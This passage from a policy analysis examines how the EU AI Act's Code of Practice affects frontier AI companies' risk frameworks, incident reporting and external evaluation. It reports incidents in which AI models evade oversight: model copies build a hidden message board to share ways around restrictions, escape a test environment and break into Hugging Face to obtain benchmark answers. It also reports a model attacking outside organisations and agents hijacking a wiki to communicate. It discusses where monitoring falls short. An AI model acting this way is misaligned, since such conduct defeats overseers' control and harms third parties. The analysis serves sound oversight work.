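OpenAI, however, calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It sets capability tiers and estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, although the Code requires tiers for all four. Other organisations have tried to write tiers for manipulation. METR included them in its free template, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes an exploratory threshold in Google's framework.

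OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release can often address manipulation better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because a persuasive article does little harm until somebody has the accounts and audience to spread it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Testing before release could hardly have identified those users.

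But monitoring evidence arrives too late to support the decision to release the model, which the Code requires a provider to justify. It can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations. If that rate applies to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be a third as high or twice as high. The count also doesn't measure harm, because one conversation could help set up thousands of fake accounts while another could cause no harm.

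OpenAI's legal framework thus restores the manipulation heading but does not commit the company to testing for manipulation before release. A better approach would be both to repeat OpenAI's 2024 comparison with newer models, to see whether they have become more persuasive, and to monitor whether anyone is exploiting that ability.

### Separating the Code from other causes

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include harmful manipulation. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. So when a company adds manipulation to a framework meant to comply with both laws, the Code is the most likely reason.

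The timing is consistent with the Code having prompted these additions. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its legal framework didn't mention manipulation, but its July 2026 summary did, just before the AI Office gained enforcement powers. The announcement might have left it out only because it was mainly about California. Google added its exploratory threshold two months after the Code came out, although its framework is voluntary and it could have had other reasons.

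California's SB 53 probably did more than the Code to make companies publish their frameworks, because it requires publication while the Code mostly allows confidentiality. Anthropic's duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but it released its compliance framework only days before SB 53 took effect.

Companies also had to produce new evidence as their models became more capable. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic would probably have needed reports like these even without the Code.

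Competition can discourage longer testing, because a company that tests for longer may release its model after its rivals. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judged risk partly by comparing themselves with competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. They also noted that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds from its final framework after its model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. They don't show that competition caused the change, but an enforceable rule would make it harder for companies to remove thresholds in this way.

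OpenAI presents its compliance mainly as a continuation of earlier work. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) cites years of model testing, system cards and outside red-teaming. The overlap between the company's old and new thresholds supports this account, though OpenAI also has an interest in looking responsible.

### Anthropic's reports before and after the Code

Anthropic's public reports allow a rough comparison within one company. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, two months before the Code, and its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August 2026. Some of the differences come from the type of document, because a system card describes a model at release, while the Risk Report makes a broader argument about the danger from the company's models.

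The 2025 card already reported serious efforts to elicit the model's capabilities. Anthropic tested versions of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which gave a better idea of what someone could do after getting past its safeguards. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

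Outside evaluators had also tested Claude Opus 4, including Apollo Research, which advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too often. By 2026, Anthropic had added outside review of its written argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for choosing reviewers for its Risk Reports and giving them access. These reviewers can object to a weak inference even if every test result is correct.

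The biggest visible change is in how Anthropic states its uncertainty. The Risk Report divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims and gives many of them a confidence rating in words. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously harmful tendencies across many situations that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. It also lists reasons it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

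This structure makes the argument easier to challenge, but verbal grades can leave a lot of room. Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, while another takes them to mean 10% and 50%. The chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards would fail to stop it is then:

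- first reader: 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.3%
- second reader: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

The second figure is about 17 times the first, even though both readers accept everything Anthropic has written. To compare companies, a regulator would need numbers or agreed ranges for such words.

Anthropic has also improved how it tests safeguards. In 2025, it relied partly on bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it then set out to build an automated system that could find as many serious weaknesses as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic compared the two on its biological-weapons safeguards, using bounties from April to September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the terms of the comparison in advance.

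The Risk Report, the outside review and the automated testing are better product evidence than Anthropic offered in 2025. But Anthropic produced them under its voluntary policy, so they are weak evidence that the Code caused the improvement. They also suggest the Code hasn't stopped Anthropic from developing new methods.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of twelve developers from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two more researchers checked the scores for consistency. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two of the four areas.

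| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
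| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by using practices that already exist. They could improve most in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%.

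A company could therefore raise its score without testing a model any better. Suppose a developer with the median score in each area adopted all the best governance practices and changed nothing else:

(16 + 17 + 21 + 75) ÷ 4 ≈ 32%

It would almost match Anthropic and OpenAI. Good governance is worth having, but a regulator that relied on a similar checklist would reward committees and audits as much as better evidence about the models.

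Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies promised in public, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. A company with strong but unpublished practices would score badly. One with useless thresholds could score well, because the criteria cover whether a process exists, not whether it works. The study discloses that SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

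The scores are also partly out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy from May 2025, not its legal framework or the 2026 version of the policy, and OpenAI's legal framework did not yet exist. Still, they found weaknesses that the Code is meant to fix. For example, no company committed to a clear process for finding new kinds of risk. The Code requires a search for such risks and open-ended testing.

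### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowing, which could reveal problems that a provider's own report leaves out.

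On 11 September, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission could require providers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

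In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A company can't answer such questions by pointing to its framework, so enforcement may produce evidence that the published documents lack.

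As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). No provider has yet received a decision on whether its evidence meets the Code, so companies don't know how strictly the AI Office will interpret terms such as "state of the art".

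### Whether the frameworks covered the incidents

The Commission's questions followed two incidents that became public in the summer. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. In the other, Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

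Küsters describes the first in more detail in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. Many copies of the model were running separate tests, but they turned an internal software tool into a shared message board and exchanged ways around their restrictions. OpenAI found the board, reset it and fixed the weaknesses that had allowed it. A copy still running rebuilt it within two days, and the copies then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring system apparently missed all of this, and staff noticed only when an unrelated outage led them to unusual traffic.

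OpenAI's legal framework covers this type of risk. It defines loss of control to include a model that evades its developer's controls, and states that models run by default in isolated environments with restricted outside access. But the framework is mainly for released models. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face model seems to fit that description, but the framework doesn't make clear which internal tests OpenAI would have assessed beforehand.

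The reach of the AI Act itself is disputed. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and argues that the duty to report serious incidents probably did not apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption makes sense for ordinary experiments but is poorly suited to ones that harm another company.

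Companies have reported some incidents. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but the European Commission would not say when OpenAI reported it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company acted "without undue delay", as Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires.

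The Code may make these incidents more likely in one respect, because the demanding tests it requires give a model a better chance of escaping the test environment. Evidence that the environment is secure therefore matters more as the tests become more demanding.

Monitoring is part of that evidence, but it is hard to do at scale. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks and 1,000 of them involve a serious attempt to break out. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce:

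- 900 correct alerts
- about 100,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, and staff might never reach the real ones. A report that gave only the monitor's 90% detection rate would still make it look good. Providers should at least report the false-alarm rate, how many alerts they investigate and how long this takes.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report comes closer to this, with a long appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including during training and evaluations, and on the limits of those methods. OpenAI's shorter legal framework has nothing comparable, partly because it is a framework rather than a report. As a result, the more relevant public evidence came from a voluntary document.

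### Self-declared evidence and evaluators inside companies

Most of the evidence under the Code comes from the companies it regulates. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

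The AI Office can ask for access to a model, but it needs staff with the expertise to use that access. Before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Even a larger team would learn little about a company's internal monitoring from external tests of the finished model.

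Charnock and colleagues propose a way to fill that gap. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees who do the same kind of work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. For AI, the proposal covers at least three subjects:

- whether the company's monitors notice harmful behaviour by internal AI agents and staff follow up the alerts
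- whether those agents can get around their security restrictions
- whether models behave as intended throughout development.

METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

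These pilots are small, but they show what a document review can miss. A company can accurately state in its framework that it monitors its agents, while an evaluator can find out whether the monitor works by attacking it. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement.

Companies worry about leaks of trade secrets, legal trouble if evaluators find misconduct, and the staff time involved. A more basic problem is independence, because evaluators would depend for access on the company they assess, even though they would not work for it, unlike the Boeing employees whom the FAA authorised to approve designs. A company could choose a friendly evaluator or end the arrangement after a critical report.

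Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators and companies to agree on access in advance. Evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, while the company could remove only sensitive information. A company that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluator why. The proposal mostly postpones reporting to governments until the practice is more mature.

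Companies could start on these terms voluntarily, but the AI Office would then depend on their goodwill for its best evidence about internal risks. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The Code has no such yearly audit, and its rules on outside evaluators concern tests of models. An evaluator could follow those rules without ever seeing the monitoring system that failed at OpenAI.
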